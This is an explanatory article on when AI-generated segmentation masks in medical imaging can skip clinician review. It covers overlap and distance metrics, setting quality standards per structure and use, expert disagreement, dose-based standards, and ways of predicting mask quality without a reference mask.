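# Deciding when AI-generated segmentation masks in medical imaging can skip human review

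## Masks, agreement scores and the review step

Medical image segmentation divides a scan into labelled regions, such as the liver, the spinal cord or a tumour. A CT or MRI scan is a stack of slices, each a grid of pixels. Because a slice has thickness, each pixel represents a small block of tissue called a voxel. A person or a program labels every voxel, and the voxels labelled as one structure form that structure's mask. Radiotherapy staff call the outline of a mask a contour.

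Drawing masks by hand is slow. In *ESR Essentials*, a European guide for radiologists, Chupetlovska, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2025) give a range of a few minutes to 150 minutes for a single lesion. AI systems, mostly neural networks trained on expert-drawn masks, produce a draft in seconds or minutes. Clinicians normally still check each draft before anyone uses it. Whether some masks can skip that check depends first on what would happen if they were wrong.

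### Three uses of a mask

In radiotherapy, staff use the mask to help decide where the radiation goes. Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy*, interviewed 32 staff at five English cancer centres and described how treatment is usually planned. The patient has a CT scan, which staff turn into a treatment plan over about two weeks. They outline the organs at risk, the healthy organs that the beams should spare, on up to a hundred slices of the scan. The oncologist outlines the tumour, and this outline is used to define the target volume, the region to treat. Staff then shape the beams so that the dose is concentrated in the target and stays low in the organs at risk. At these centres, AI drafts the outlines of the organs at risk, and the oncologist still outlines the tumour.

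An error in the outlines directly affects the dose. If the outline of an organ is too small, the plan may not protect the part left out. If it is too large, the planner may reduce the dose to the tumour to spare tissue that needed no protection. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) describes both errors and adds that a few millimetres matter much more where the dose falls off steeply than elsewhere.

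*Adaptive radiotherapy incident-informed team training* (Forghani, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which someone drew part of the tumour outline in the wrong place while the team was redrawing and replanning on the day of treatment. Nobody noticed until a scan midway through the session. When the researchers recreated the error in a simulator, part of the liver received the full 1,000 centigray meant for the tumour in that session. A person made this mistake, but the planning software would have treated an AI system's mistake the same way. Most errors have far smaller effects. In 78% of the studies reviewed in *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (Baroudi, Brock and colleagues, 2023), the dose difference between plans built on automatic and on manual contours was either absent or clinically acceptable. That is reassuring about the typical patient,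 but an average over patients can still hide a single bad plan.

In diagnosis, software calculates the size of a tumour or heart chamber by counting the voxels in the mask and multiplying by the volume of one voxel. An error in the mask can therefore hide a tumour's growth or make a stable tumour seem to grow. It can also move a patient across a diagnostic threshold. Ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat, is calculated from the ventricle's volumes when full and when contracted. If the true volumes are 150 and 92 millilitres, the ejection fraction is 58/150, or 39%, which is below the 40% threshold for one common type of heart failure. If the mask of the contracted ventricle misses 5 millilitres, the result is 42%, above the threshold. *Development of automated neural network prediction for echocardiographic left ventricular ejection fraction*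 identifies this risk of misclassifying heart failure and then giving the wrong treatment, for a network whose masks overlapped well with the experts' on average.

A measurement can look plausible even when the mask is wrong. *A comparison of vendor artificial intelligence solutions for automated post-processing* found that errors in the volumes of the full and contracted heart often cancelled out, so the ejection fraction looked stable even though the volumes were wrong. For a few difficult patients, some of the products skipped several slices in the middle of the heart or returned no usable mask.

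Population research uses large numbers of masks. *Cardiac digital twins at scale from MRI* describes a pipeline that processed the heart scans of 54,926 participants in UK Biobank, a long-running British health study. No treatment depends on any one of these masks, but Robinson, Valindria and colleagues (2019) warned in *Automated quality control in image segmentation* that measurements from failed masks can lead a study to incorrect conclusions. Scattered errors mostly add noise, but errors that cluster in one group of people, such as those with unusual hearts, are worse because they can be mistaken for a biological difference.

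### Ordinary review

Review is most formal in radiotherapy. The Royal College of Radiologists asks for a check of every automatic contour for every patient. The reviewer opens the scan with the contours drawn over it and goes through each structure slice by slice in three planes (from above, from the front and from the side). The target and the organs beside it come first. The reviewer accepts a contour that is right, edits one that is partly wrong, and may find it quicker to redraw one that is mostly wrong. The reviewer then approves the result and is responsible for its use. The College advises against edits that would not affect the treatment plan.

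At the English centres, a radiographer, dosimetrist or clinical scientist often makes the first corrections to the contours, and the oncologist then signs them off. One oncologist told Baeza and colleagues that about 75% of contours needed no changes, 25% needed small changes and 2% had to be redrawn from scratch. These figures are rough guesses and add up to 102%. Some failures are obvious. For example, a radiographer described a tool that, when patients lay face down, swapped left and right and drew the top of the thigh bone as a small square outside the body.

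Research teams check faster and in less detail. In *Quality control of cardiac magnetic resonance imaging segmentation, feature tracking, aortic flow* (Chadalavada, Rauseo and colleagues, 2024), six clinicians graded the automatic analysis of 1,987 UK Biobank heart scans as good, satisfactory or poor. Each scan came with about thirty short videos, and grading took a median of 32 seconds per scan.

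When software draws the contours, most of the remaining staff time in the clinic goes to checking them. For ten organs in the head and neck, *AI-Based Dose Compliance of Secondary Organs at Risk* reports that contouring took an average of 21.2 minutes by hand and 0.33 minutes by AI, but 9.25 minutes once staff had verified and adjusted the AI's contours. *Automated deep learning segmentation and planning for left-sided breast radiotherapy* estimates that the current way of contouring and planning takes 85 minutes of active staff time per patient. With automatic contours and plans, the estimate is 20 to 75 minutes, depending on how much the oncologist has to adjust. The argument for skipping review therefore rests on saving staff time. Review also doesn't guarantee a correct mask, since reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that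 it is wrong.

### Scores of agreement

To put a number on the quality of a mask, researchers compare it with a reference mask, one that experts drew or approved. The usual measure is the Dice score. If A is the set of voxels in one mask and B the set in the other, then

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

where |A| is the number of voxels in A and A ∩ B is the set of voxels that the masks share. The score is 0 when they share nothing and 1 when they are identical. Take a single slice on which the reference mask has 100 pixels and the AI's mask has 80, and suppose that 72 pixels are in both. The Dice score is 2 × 72 / (100 + 80) = 0.80. The AI has missed 28 pixels of the organ and added 8 that do not belong to it, but the score does not separate the two kinds of error, and it carries no information about where they are.

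The Dice score also depends on the size of the structure. Shifting a 10 by 10 pixel square sideways by one pixel leaves 90 of its 100 pixels overlapping the original, for a Dice score of 0.90. The same shift gives a 100 by 100 pixel square a score of 0.99, although the boundary error is identical. This is one reason small structures such as the optic nerves tend to score worse than the lungs.

Surface Dice compares outlines instead of volumes. It is the share of the two surfaces that lies within a stated distance of each other, called the tolerance. With a tolerance of one pixel, both shifted squares would score a perfect 1. Baroudi and colleagues cite a comparison of 13 measures on 49 scans of the female pelvis, in which surface Dice with a tolerance of 1 to 3 millimetres best matched clinicians' judgement of acceptability.

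The Hausdorff distance is the largest gap between the surfaces of two masks, measured from each point on either surface to the nearest point on the other. A single stray voxel 50 millimetres from the liver hardly changes the liver's Dice score but raises the Hausdorff distance to about 50 millimetres. Researchers therefore often report the 95th percentile of these gaps, which ignores the largest 5%. This makes the measure more stable, but it can miss a small error in a dangerous place.

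None of these measures is enough to determine whether a mask is fit for use. In *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software*, experts rated one mask of a partly collapsed lung a failure despite its good scores. They passed some masks of the oesophagus and bladder that had scored badly, in part because the errors were easy to correct. The reference mask is itself only an expert opinion. In *Radiotherapy quality assurance in the PRO-GLIO trial*, specialists from twelve Scandinavian institutions outlined the same two brain tumours. For the first patient, the volume of visible tumour they outlined ranged from 24 to 75 cubic centimetres.

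### Measured and predicted quality

All three measures need a reference mask, which a new patient does not have. If an expert had already drawn one, the AI's mask would be unnecessary. Robinson and colleagues note that no one can routinely compare masks with a reference once a system is in clinical use. Any quality score shown with a new patient's mask is therefore an estimate, called a predicted quality score.

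A measured average Dice score is easy to confuse with a predicted score for a single mask, because the two numbers look the same. A vendor may report an average of 0.93 measured on other patients, which doesn't show whether today's mask is one of the bad ones. A program may also show 0.93 next to today's mask, but that score is a prediction. For one heart scan that did have a reference mask, Robinson and colleagues predicted a Dice score of 0.904 and then measured 0.944. This error wouldn't matter if the clinic required 0.70, but if it required 0.92, an acceptable mask would fail.

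*Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task* (2026) shows how much can depend on whether the Dice score is true or estimated. AI coding agents tried to improve masks over several rounds. When the agents could see the true Dice score, 1.1% of the masks still failed at the end. When they relied on estimators they had trained themselves, 16.8% failed, hardly better than the 18.2% with no estimator. Across all the masks, the estimated ranking followed the true one fairly closely, with a rank correlation of 0.66 to 0.88 (1 would be perfect), but among competing versions of the same patient's mask the correlation fell to 0.25. A clinic that wants to sort patients into "check" and "skip" needs to rank masks across patients more than it needs to compare versions of one patient's mask, so the high failure rate is weaker evidence against using estimators for that purpose than it seems.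 But the estimators had learned partly from artificially damaged masks, and they were much better at spotting that kind of damage than at judging the segmentation program's real errors.

### Four levels of checking

A clinic or research group can have people check every mask, only the masks that a program flags, a random sample, or none. Flagging needs two thresholds. The quality standard is the lowest true quality at which a mask is fit for its use. The cut-off is the lowest predicted score at which a mask is accepted without review. Masks that score below the cut-off are flagged. An accepted mask that does not meet the quality standard is an unflagged failure.

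One experiment by Robinson and colleagues is detailed enough to compare the four levels. They made 4,805 heart masks with an older segmentation method, deliberately varying the quality. Comparison with each scan's reference mask showed that 589 were poor, meaning they had a Dice score below 0.70. They also predicted each score without the reference and flagged masks predicted to score below 0.70. This caught 443 of the poor masks and wrongly flagged 77 good ones. The figures for the random sample are those expected by chance.

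| Level of checking | Masks a person opens | Poor masks nobody opens |
|---|---|---|
| Every mask | 4,805 | 0 |
| Flagged masks only | 520 | 146 |
| Random sample of the same size | 520 | about 525 |
| None | 0 | 589 |

Reviewing only flagged masks cuts the review work by almost nine-tenths but lets a quarter of the poor masks through. A clinic could not expect these exact figures, because the share of poor masks was artificial and the authors call the 0.70 threshold somewhat arbitrary. The first row also overstates how well human reviewers do, since a reviewer can open a poor mask and approve it.

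All four levels are in use or have serious advocates. Full review is the rule in radiotherapy. For flagging, *Automated Quality-Controlled Cardiovascular Magnetic Resonance Pericardial Fat Quantification* reports predicted Dice scores for masks of the fat around the heart in 45,519 UK Biobank scans. Of these, 94.3% were rated medium or good, which would leave about 2,600 for human review. For partial checking, radiologists evaluated and corrected 10% of the public AI masks described in *AI generated annotations for Breast, Brain, Liver, Lungs, and Prostate cancer collections*. Checking a random sample is a good way to estimate how often a system fails, but it is a poor way to find the particular masks that failed, as the table shows.

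Chadalavada and colleagues come close to recommending the fourth level. More than 95% of their scans passed the visual check, and they advise dropping detailed checks for the rest of UK Biobank and deleting extreme measurements instead. They base this on the average heart measurements, which came out the same either way. With so few failures, though, the averages would barely change whichever method the team chose, and a wrong mask that yields an ordinary-looking volume would not be deleted. The comparison also left out people with known heart disease. In a sick population an extreme value may reflect the disease itself, so they suggest that someone look at the outliers before deleting them, which is a form of flagging.

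Choosing between these levels means weighing staff time against unflagged failures, and a predicted score doesn't settle that choice. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) points out that methods of this kind produce scores or rankings but don't determine how much a reviewer should see or what fraction of the errors would then stay hidden. Staff time is easier to estimate. Checking and adjusting masks takes about nine minutes per head and neck patient, so a clinic with 500 such patients a year spends about 74 hours on it. Skipping review for 400 of them would save at most 60 hours, and probably much less, because the masks that skip review should be the ones that needed the least editing. The clinic has to weigh those hours against how many of the 400 unreviewed cases contain a failure and what each failure would do to the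 patient.

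## Deciding what counts as a good enough mask, and what 98 percent agreement means

A clinic needs to set a quality standard before it can count the failures among its unreviewed masks. For example, it might skip review when a mask agrees 98% with an expert's, though no published workflow appears to use that rule. "98% agreement" could mean three different things, and a mask can pass under one meaning and fail under another.

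### Three readings of 98 percent

Read literally, 98 percent agreement means that the AI's mask and an expert's mask have a Dice score of 0.98. *Deep-Learning-Based Segmentation of the Shoulder from MRI with Inference Accuracy Prediction* has the nearest published figures and sets the threshold for an accurate mask at a Dice score of 0.975 for bones and 0.925 for muscles. But it compared each mask with a manually corrected copy of itself. A person correcting a mask leaves alone any part of the outline that looks acceptable, so the copy stays close to the original and the score is high. Experts who draw from scratch can differ far more. For the first brain tumour in the PRO-GLIO trial, the smallest outline was 24 cubic centimetres and the largest was 75. Even if the smallest lay entirely inside the largest, their Dice score would be only 2 × 24 / (24 + 75) = 0.48, so no mask could have scored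 0.98 against both.

98 percent agreement could instead mean that a program predicts a Dice score of 0.98 for a new mask. If that prediction were too high by 0.04, the size of the error in the earlier heart scan example, the true score would be 0.94.

The 98% could also describe a batch of masks: experts would accept 98 out of every 100. This can be true when the scores themselves are well below 0.98. For *Automated Segmentation of Fetal Intracranial Volume in Three‐Dimensional Ultrasound Using Deep Learning*, one expert graded 2,040 masks of the space inside the fetal skull without seeing the automatic quality scores. The expert rated almost all the masks that scored 0.90 or more "great" or "okay", but only about 67% of those between 0.85 and 0.90. (The score measured overlap with a standard template fitted to each scan, so it is not directly comparable with overlap with an expert's mask.)

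A 98% acceptance rate is also less reassuring per patient than per mask. Planning for a brain tumour can involve 17 organs at risk. If each mask has a 2% chance of being unacceptable and failures are independent, 29% of patients (1 − 0.98¹⁷) will have at least one unacceptable mask. Failures probably cluster in difficult cases, which would lower the 29% but mean that each affected patient had several bad masks.

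### Why one Dice score cannot serve every structure

Suppose that an organ is a sphere of radius r and that the AI's outline lies a distance t inside the true surface all the way round. The volume of a sphere is proportional to the cube of its radius, so

Dice = 2(r − t)³ / (r³ + (r − t)³)

The third column of the table gives the score when t is 1 millimetre, roughly the width of a pixel on many CT scans. The last column gives the largest t at which the score is still 0.98.

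| Radius | Volume | Dice score with a 1 mm error | Largest error that scores 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.5 ml | 0.68 | 0.07 mm |
| 10 mm | 4.2 ml | 0.84 | 0.13 mm |
| 25 mm | 65 ml | 0.94 | 0.33 mm |
| 50 mm | 524 ml | 0.97 | 0.66 mm |
| 75 mm | 1,767 ml | 0.98 | 0.99 mm |

Only the largest sphere, about the size of a large liver, reaches 0.98 with a 1 mm error. To reach 0.98, the 10 mm sphere would need an outline accurate to about an eighth of a pixel. So a clinic that required 0.98 for everything would send nearly every small organ to a reviewer, however good the AI was. If the clinic lowered the requirement to 0.84 to suit the 10 mm sphere, it would allow an error of nearly 8 mm all round the largest one.

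With large organs, the danger is that a serious local error can barely change the Dice score. If a mask of a 1,000 ml organ misses a 10 ml lobe but is otherwise perfect, the score is 2 × 990 / (1,000 + 990) = 0.995. A round lobe of that volume is 27 mm across. A 1 mm error all round a 1,000 ml sphere, which might make no difference to the patient, gives a score of 0.976. A requirement of 0.98 would therefore pass the mask with the missing lobe and fail the mask with the 1 mm error. The lobe makes up less than 5% of the organ's surface, so its absence would affect the full Hausdorff distance but might not affect the 95th percentile.

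Clinical tests show the small-organ effect. In *Cross‐anatomical evaluation of a deep‐learning auto‐contouring system*, masks of the optic chiasm, where the optic nerves cross, had low Dice scores although the distances between the outlines stayed within clinically acceptable limits. But scores also differ between organs because the software draws some of them badly. *Geometric and dosimetric evaluation of a commercial AI auto‐contouring tool* reports an average surface Dice between 0.82 and 0.97 for a group of organs that included the bladder, kidneys and liver. For the duodenum it was 0.32, and the AI's masks had on average 2.8 times the volume of the manual ones. A clinic has good reason to accept a lower Dice score for the chiasm because its small size lowers the score, but that reason doesn't apply to the duodenum.

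### What clinicians accept

If no single Dice score is enough, a clinic could ask its clinicians which masks they would accept. Their verdicts often differ from what the scores suggest. In *Eliminating Physician Dependency Bottlenecks in Automated Segmentation Quality Assurance*, Jockisch, Bramlet and Sedighi had assumed from the Dice scores that 90% of masks would pass, but physicians judged only 52.7% of 402 masks clinically accurate. The researchers don't explain how they arrived at 90%, so the 52.7% pass rate is firmer evidence than the size of the gap. They also trained a model to predict the verdicts from how well separate AI systems agreed on each scan. It was right up to 82% of the time, about as good as the Dice score, which needs a reference mask.

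van den Oever, van Veldhuizen and colleagues (2022), in *Qualitative Evaluation of Common Quantitative Metrics for Clinical Acceptance of Automatic Segmentation*, looked for a Dice score above which clinicians accept everything. Three radiologists each judged AI outlines of the heart on 101 CT slices, and the majority decided. They accepted 76 slices and rejected 25. They rejected none of the 20 slices with a Dice score above 0.96, but below that level they accepted some and rejected others. The researchers suggest that 0.96 might work as a minimum, while warning that 20 slices is a very small sample. It is: if radiologists would really reject 14% of such slices, a sample of 20 would still contain no rejections about one time in twenty. These were also single slices, and a whole heart mask has many slices on which to fail.

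Some of the mismatch came from a disagreement about what counts as heart. The reference masks left out the aorta, but the radiologists saw each slice on its own and often couldn't tell where the heart ended and the aorta began, so they accepted ten slices that scored badly.

Masks with modest scores can also be useful. In *AUGMENT*, McCague, Buddenkotte and colleagues tested AI masks of ovarian cancer that had spread. The average Dice score was 0.72 for disease in the pelvis and ovaries and 0.64 for disease in the omentum, a sheet of fatty tissue in the abdomen. Twenty clinicians could tell the AI's masks from manual ones more often than chance. But when an experienced radiologist scored unlabelled masks of 27 scans from 0 to 7, based on the kinds of error in them, the scores for the AI's masks did not differ significantly from the scores for masks by three radiology trainees.

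That result supports using the AI for a first draft, but it is a poor argument for skipping review. The trainees' own masks averaged 3.22 out of 7. Masks that a trainee corrected from the AI's draft averaged 4.59 and took 57% less time than drawing by hand, so review added a good deal of quality here. With one scorer and 27 scans, the study also can't rule out a moderate difference between the AI and the trainees. In its comparison of AI and manual masks, clinicians gave lower marks to human masks that they mistook for the AI's, so people who judge masks to set a standard shouldn't know who or what drew them.

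Clinicians also disagree with each other. Eight specialists from three American academic centres graded AI outlines of brain tumours on 60 scans from 1 (not acceptable) to 4 (acceptable without changes), with four specialists grading each scan. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, was only 0.34. On 20 of the scans, the highest and lowest grades were at least two steps apart. Most of the specialists who graded some scans twice gave fairly consistent grades, but they differed from each other over where "acceptable" ended and "needs minor changes" began. The average grade was only weakly related to the Dice score, with a rank correlation of 0.23, and more strongly to the 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance, at 0.51. Whether "an expert would accept" a mask therefore depends heavily on the expert, so the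 majority view of several is safer than one person's.

The wording of the question put to raters also matters. The experts in *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software* were judging drafts that someone would edit, so they could forgive errors that were easy to correct, such as missing slices. If a mask skips review, nobody adds the missing slices, so clinicians have to judge whether they would use the mask exactly as it is.

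### Disagreement between experts as a yardstick

Where experts differ, it seems unfair to require an AI to agree with one of them more closely than they agree with each other. Lin, Wahid and colleagues made this idea a rule in *E pluribus unum*. They had several experts outline each structure, calculated the Dice score for every pair of experts, and used the median as the threshold of acceptability. They set the tolerance for surface Dice in a similar way, from the typical distance between the experts' surfaces. Each structure gets its own threshold, so small organs are no longer at a disadvantage. The researchers used the thresholds to test outlines pooled from several non-experts. The median would be a strict standard for single masks in one respect, since half of the expert pairs score below it.

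Other researchers have applied the idea more loosely. *Deep Learning-Based CT Segmentation of a Non-radiopaque Hydrogel Rectal Spacer* tested AI masks of the gel that doctors inject to push the rectum away from the prostate. The team required a Dice score of at least 0.75 and an average distance between surfaces of at most 2.0 mm. They fixed both limits in advance, based on how much human observers' outlines differ in the pelvis and on published benchmarks for commercial software. *Non-inferiority of deep learning ischemic stroke segmentation on non-contrast CT* set a more generous limit, allowing the AI's agreement with the experts to fall short of the experts' agreement with each other by up to 20% of the measure's range. For the Dice score that is 0.20, so if two experts scored 0.60 with each other, the AI could pass with 0.40.

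The more the experts disagree, the easier the standard becomes to meet. The experts in the PRO-GLIO trial would set a very lenient one for that first brain tumour, although a target outlined too small could leave tumour untreated. Disagreement between experts limits how precisely anyone can measure a mask's quality, but it doesn't show how much error the patient can tolerate.

*Statistical Testing of Overlap-Based Performance Between an AI Segmentation Device*, by Hu, Sahiner and colleagues at the FDA, the US agency that regulates medical devices, presents a formal test based on the same comparison. The researchers wanted to avoid merging several experts' masks into one reference and choosing a Dice cut-off when no clinical cut-off is widely accepted. An earlier study of eye scans, *Statistical framework for validation without ground truth of choroidal thickness changes detection*, had already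 defined a method as on a par with experts if it agrees with each of them at least as often as they agree with each other.

Several experts and the AI outline the same structure on every test scan. For each scan, the researchers average the Dice scores of all the pairs of experts, then average the AI's Dice scores with each expert, and subtract:

difference = average Dice between experts − average Dice between AI and experts

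If three experts have scores of 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82 with each other, their average is 0.80. If the AI scores 0.73, 0.75 and 0.77 with them, its average is 0.75, a difference of 0.05. The researchers then average the differences over all the scans and calculate a 95% confidence interval. If the whole interval is above zero, the AI agrees with the experts significantly less than they agree with each other. If the whole interval is below zero, the AI agrees with them more. If the interval includes zero, the test has found no significant difference, but the researchers stress that this doesn't prove the AI and the experts are the same.

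They tried the test on lung nodules in 124 CT images. Four radiologists had an average agreement score of 0.76 with each other, and a simple AI model had an average of 0.69 with them. The difference was 0.072, with an interval from 0.058 to 0.087, so the model was not interchangeable with the radiologists. The 0.69 would be hard to interpret without the radiologists' 0.76 for comparison. In May 2026 the method appeared under the name SegAgree in the FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*, which recommends it especially for borderline results.

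The original test covers only overlap. Hu, Sahiner and colleagues extended it to the Hausdorff distance in *Generalized Statistical Testing of Interchangeability in Performance Between an AI Segmentation Device*. In some simulations, one measure often missed a disagreement that the other detected more reliably, so they advise using both.

The test's main limitation for deciding whether to skip review is that it only assesses average performance. Suppose the experts' agreement with each other averages 0.80, and an AI matches that on 98 of 100 scans but misses the organ completely on the other two. The average difference is only 0.016, with an interval of roughly −0.006 to 0.038, so the AI passes the test even though two patients have no usable mask. The test can help a clinic decide whether a product is worth considering, but the clinic still needs a standard to apply to each mask. It could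 build one by making the same comparison on each scan, if several experts outlined every case in its calibration set.

### Standards based on dose or measurement

A standard can also be based on the consequences of an error, which in radiotherapy means its effect on the dose. The review *Salivary glands auto-segmentation in head and neck radiotherapy* points out that the errors that matter most, those where the dose falls off steeply, may barely change the Dice score. *Implementation of intelligent All‐in‐one technology in rectal cancer radiotherapy* reports a correlation of 0.63, for target volumes, between the Dice score and the change in how closely the dose fits the target. Overlap is therefore informative about dose, but much of the variation has other causes.

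In *A dual-layer quality assurance approach leveraging dose prediction*, Poel, Kamath and colleagues (2025) built a dose-based standard for 17 organs at risk in and around the brain. They took expert contours for 30 patients and altered them by hand to imitate realistic errors. For each altered contour, they made a new treatment plan and compared its doses with those of the original plan. They then rated the contour green, yellow or red on four measures of shape and dose, using limits specific to each organ. Each green scored zero points, each yellow one and each red three. Of the 507 contours, 180 scored three or more points and were counted as critical.

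A clinic can hardly make a second plan for every new contour to decide whether it needs review, so the team's tool predicts the dose. It also compares the contour's shape with one from a separate AI model. The tool flagged 317 contours, including 173 of the 180 critical ones. Seven of the 190 it cleared were critical, a failure rate of 3.7% among accepted masks. They included an optic nerve, a lens, a cochlea and two pituitary glands. The researchers present the tool as a way to direct clinicians' attention, not to replace them. The test used hand-made errors and one type of treatment at one hospital, so the 3.7% may not hold elsewhere.

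Under a dose-based standard, the same error can pass for one patient and fail for another whose tumour is closer to the organ. This is an advantage because the error is more dangerous for the second patient. But someone still has to decide how much extra dose is too much. Poel and colleagues point out that clinicians have agreed on limits for the total dose to each organ, but not on how large an increase or decrease is acceptable below those limits. A clinic also has to measure the dose to the reference mask, because if the AI omits part of an organ, the dose within the AI's mask can look safe while the omitted part receives too much.

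When a mask is used for measurement, the standard should limit the error in that measurement. In the earlier example of ejection fraction, the mask that moved the patient across the 40% threshold had a Dice score of 0.97. Requiring 0.98 would not have solved this, because a mask with that score can still miss 3.6 of the ventricle's 92 ml, which gives an ejection fraction of 41%. An error of 2 ml is enough to bring this patient to the threshold, but it would hardly matter for someone with an ejection fraction of 60%. A clinic could allow a fixed error in the measurement and have a reviewer check the mask of every patient near a diagnostic threshold.

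One limit in the stroke study was that the difference in volume between the AI's mask and an expert's could exceed the difference between two experts by at most 3 ml. A volume limit needs to be combined with a limit on distance or overlap, because a mask in the wrong place can have the right volume. In population research, random errors of a few millilitres may be harmless, and the standard should focus on whether the average error is the same in the groups that a study compares.

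### Writing a standard for each structure and use

Many of the numbers in circulation were never meant as clinical standards. *AdaSwitch3D*, a study of breast tumour masks, notes that the often-quoted Dice score of 0.70 is a rule of thumb that nobody has validated for that task, and that the acceptable level depends on the use. A clinic will usually have to write its own standards, one for each combination of structure and use. A reasonable order of work is:

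1. Define the structure, including where it starts and stops. Otherwise differences of definition will look like failures. In the cross-anatomical evaluation, many corrections to the brainstem were at its upper and lower ends, and the researchers put most such inconsistencies down to differing definitions.
2. Write down what an error could do to the patient or the study, and choose a measure that reflects it. For an organ at risk this is usually the dose to the reference mask, and for a diagnostic measurement the error in that measurement.
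3. Set the limit from the consequence, such as the maximum safe dose to the organ or the distance to a diagnostic threshold.
4. Have several experts outline a sample of cases independently. If they differ from each other by more than the limit, the clinic can't tell reliably whether a mask meets it, and the structure should stay under full review.
5. Add a limit for local errors that the main measure could miss, such as a maximum distance between surfaces or a ban on missing slices. Much looser limits, designed to catch only gross failures, can supplement this but not replace it.
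6. Show past masks to several clinicians who don't know the scores or who drew the masks, and ask whether they would use each one unchanged. Where the majority disagrees with the standard, find out why and revise one or the other.
7. Fix the standard before testing the AI against it, so that the software's performance doesn't influence the limit. The clinic can then choose a cut-off for the predicted score, which is a separate, statistical decision.

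For the brainstem in radiotherapy, the standard might be: "The mask covers every slice between the agreed upper and lower landmarks. On the side facing the target, no part of its surface is more than 3 mm from the reference mask. When staff plan with the AI's mask, the maximum dose to the reference brainstem stays within the clinic's limit." The 3 mm is a placeholder, and each clinic would have to justify its own figure from how steeply the dose in its plans falls off on that side. Staff can use this standard, which doesn't include a Dice score, to pass or fail any past case that has a reference mask.

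## Scoring a mask when there is no reference to compare it with

A new patient has no reference mask, so a mask's quality score has to be predicted from other information. This could be the network's probabilities for each voxel, other masks of the same scan, reference masks of other patients, or a large collection of old masks of known quality. The choice largely determines which bad masks go unflagged.

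Nearly all these methods predict the Dice score or a measure that correlates with it, and none of those described below predicts dose. They give only indirect information to a clinic whose standard concerns dose or the position of one surface. Such a clinic may also need a dose predictor like the one Poel and colleagues built.

### The network's own probabilities

A segmentation network computes, for every voxel, the probability p that the voxel belongs to the structure. The mask usually consists of the voxels where p is above 0.5. A voxel with a probability of 0.99 looks safer than one with 0.55, and the usual measure of this doubt is the entropy:

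entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 1 when p is 0.5. The simplest predicted quality score is the average entropy over all voxels in the scan. A low average suggests a good mask. The score takes almost no extra computation because the network has already computed the probabilities.

Averaging entropy over a whole scan can make a mask that misses part of an organ look more certain than a correct one. Suppose two scans have a million voxels each. In the first, the mask of a large organ is correct. Its edge runs through 40,000 voxels with a probability of 0.89, which is an entropy of 0.5, because the exact edge of an organ is nearly always a little uncertain. The average for the scan is 40,000 × 0.5 / 1,000,000 = 0.020. In the second scan, the organ is small and has only 5,000 such edge voxels, but the mask also misses a lobe of 5,000 voxels.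 The network gave the voxels in the lobe a probability of 0.32, which is an entropy of 0.9. The average for this scan is (5,000 × 0.5 + 5,000 × 0.9) / 1,000,000 = 0.007, about a third of the average for the scan with the correct mask.

Large organs score badly because they have larger boundaries, and a local error barely changes the average because hundreds of thousands of voxels are obviously background. A network can also be confidently wrong. If it had given the missing lobe a probability of 0.01, the lobe would have added less than 0.001 to the average, and no way of averaging could have revealed the error.

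*Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) tested several remedies on scans of brains, hearts, prostates, lungs and kidneys. One leaves out a band four pixels wide around the edge of the mask. Another moves a small box, ten pixels along each side, across the scan and uses the uncertainty of the least certain box as the score for the whole mask. These two gave minor improvements at best, and which worked better depended on the dataset.

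A more ambitious remedy is to train a small statistical model to estimate the Dice score from the pattern of probabilities. Five simple features worked at least as well as a much larger set of texture measurements: the average confidence inside the mask, outside it and along its edge, the size of the mask, and the number of separate pieces. The model clearly beat the plain average on most datasets but failed badly on the prostate scans, perhaps because there were only 26 training cases. The plain average for a single network was clearly better than a random ordering only for hearts and prostates.

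### Agreement between several masks

If several models outline the same organ and their masks differ widely, at least some of the masks must be wrong. Pairwise Dice measures how closely the masks agree by averaging the Dice scores of all possible pairs. M masks form M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so five masks form ten.

Suppose five models produce masks of 100, 98, 96, 94 and 60 ml, with each smaller mask entirely inside the larger ones. The Dice score of any two masks is then twice the smaller volume divided by the sum of the two volumes.

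| | 98 ml | 96 ml | 94 ml | 60 ml |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100 ml** | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| **98 ml** | | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| **96 ml** | | | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| **94 ml** | | | | 0.78 |

The ten scores have an average of 0.90 and a minimum of 0.75. Their median is 0.97, because six of the ten pairs don't involve the 60 ml mask. If a second model had produced the 60 ml mask instead of the 94 ml one, the average would have dropped to 0.85 and the median to 0.77. A clinic that uses the median therefore ignores a single odd mask out of five, while one that uses the minimum will flag far more cases.

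These numbers reflect how difficult the scan is and don't directly estimate the quality of the final mask. Programs usually make that mask by averaging the models' probabilities, so the one small mask might hardly affect it. For one Covid patient whose lung masks Zenk and colleagues examined, pairwise Dice was far from the true Dice score. This mismatch doesn't matter if the clinic only wants to sort masks from worst to best, but a pairwise Dice of 0.90 can't be read as a true Dice of 0.90.

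The simplest way to get the extra masks is to train the same type of network several times from different random starting points, which produces an ensemble. Many developers already have one because they use nnU-Net, an open-source program for building segmentation networks. It normally trains five networks by cross-validation, each on a different four-fifths of the training cases, and averages their output. Comparing the five masks before averaging them requires no further training. This comparison should work best on kinds of cases that were rare in training. If only a few patients had very small tumours, each network learned from a slightly different set of them, so the networks' masks of a new small tumour are likely to differ.

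Dropout takes less computation. During training, developers often switch off random units in a network so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. If they keep doing this after training, the same network produces a slightly different mask each time it runs. Zenk and colleagues ran the network ten times per scan for most datasets. A third approach alters the scan. The program flips or rotates it, or adds a little noise, segments each version, reverses any flip or rotation, and compares the masks.

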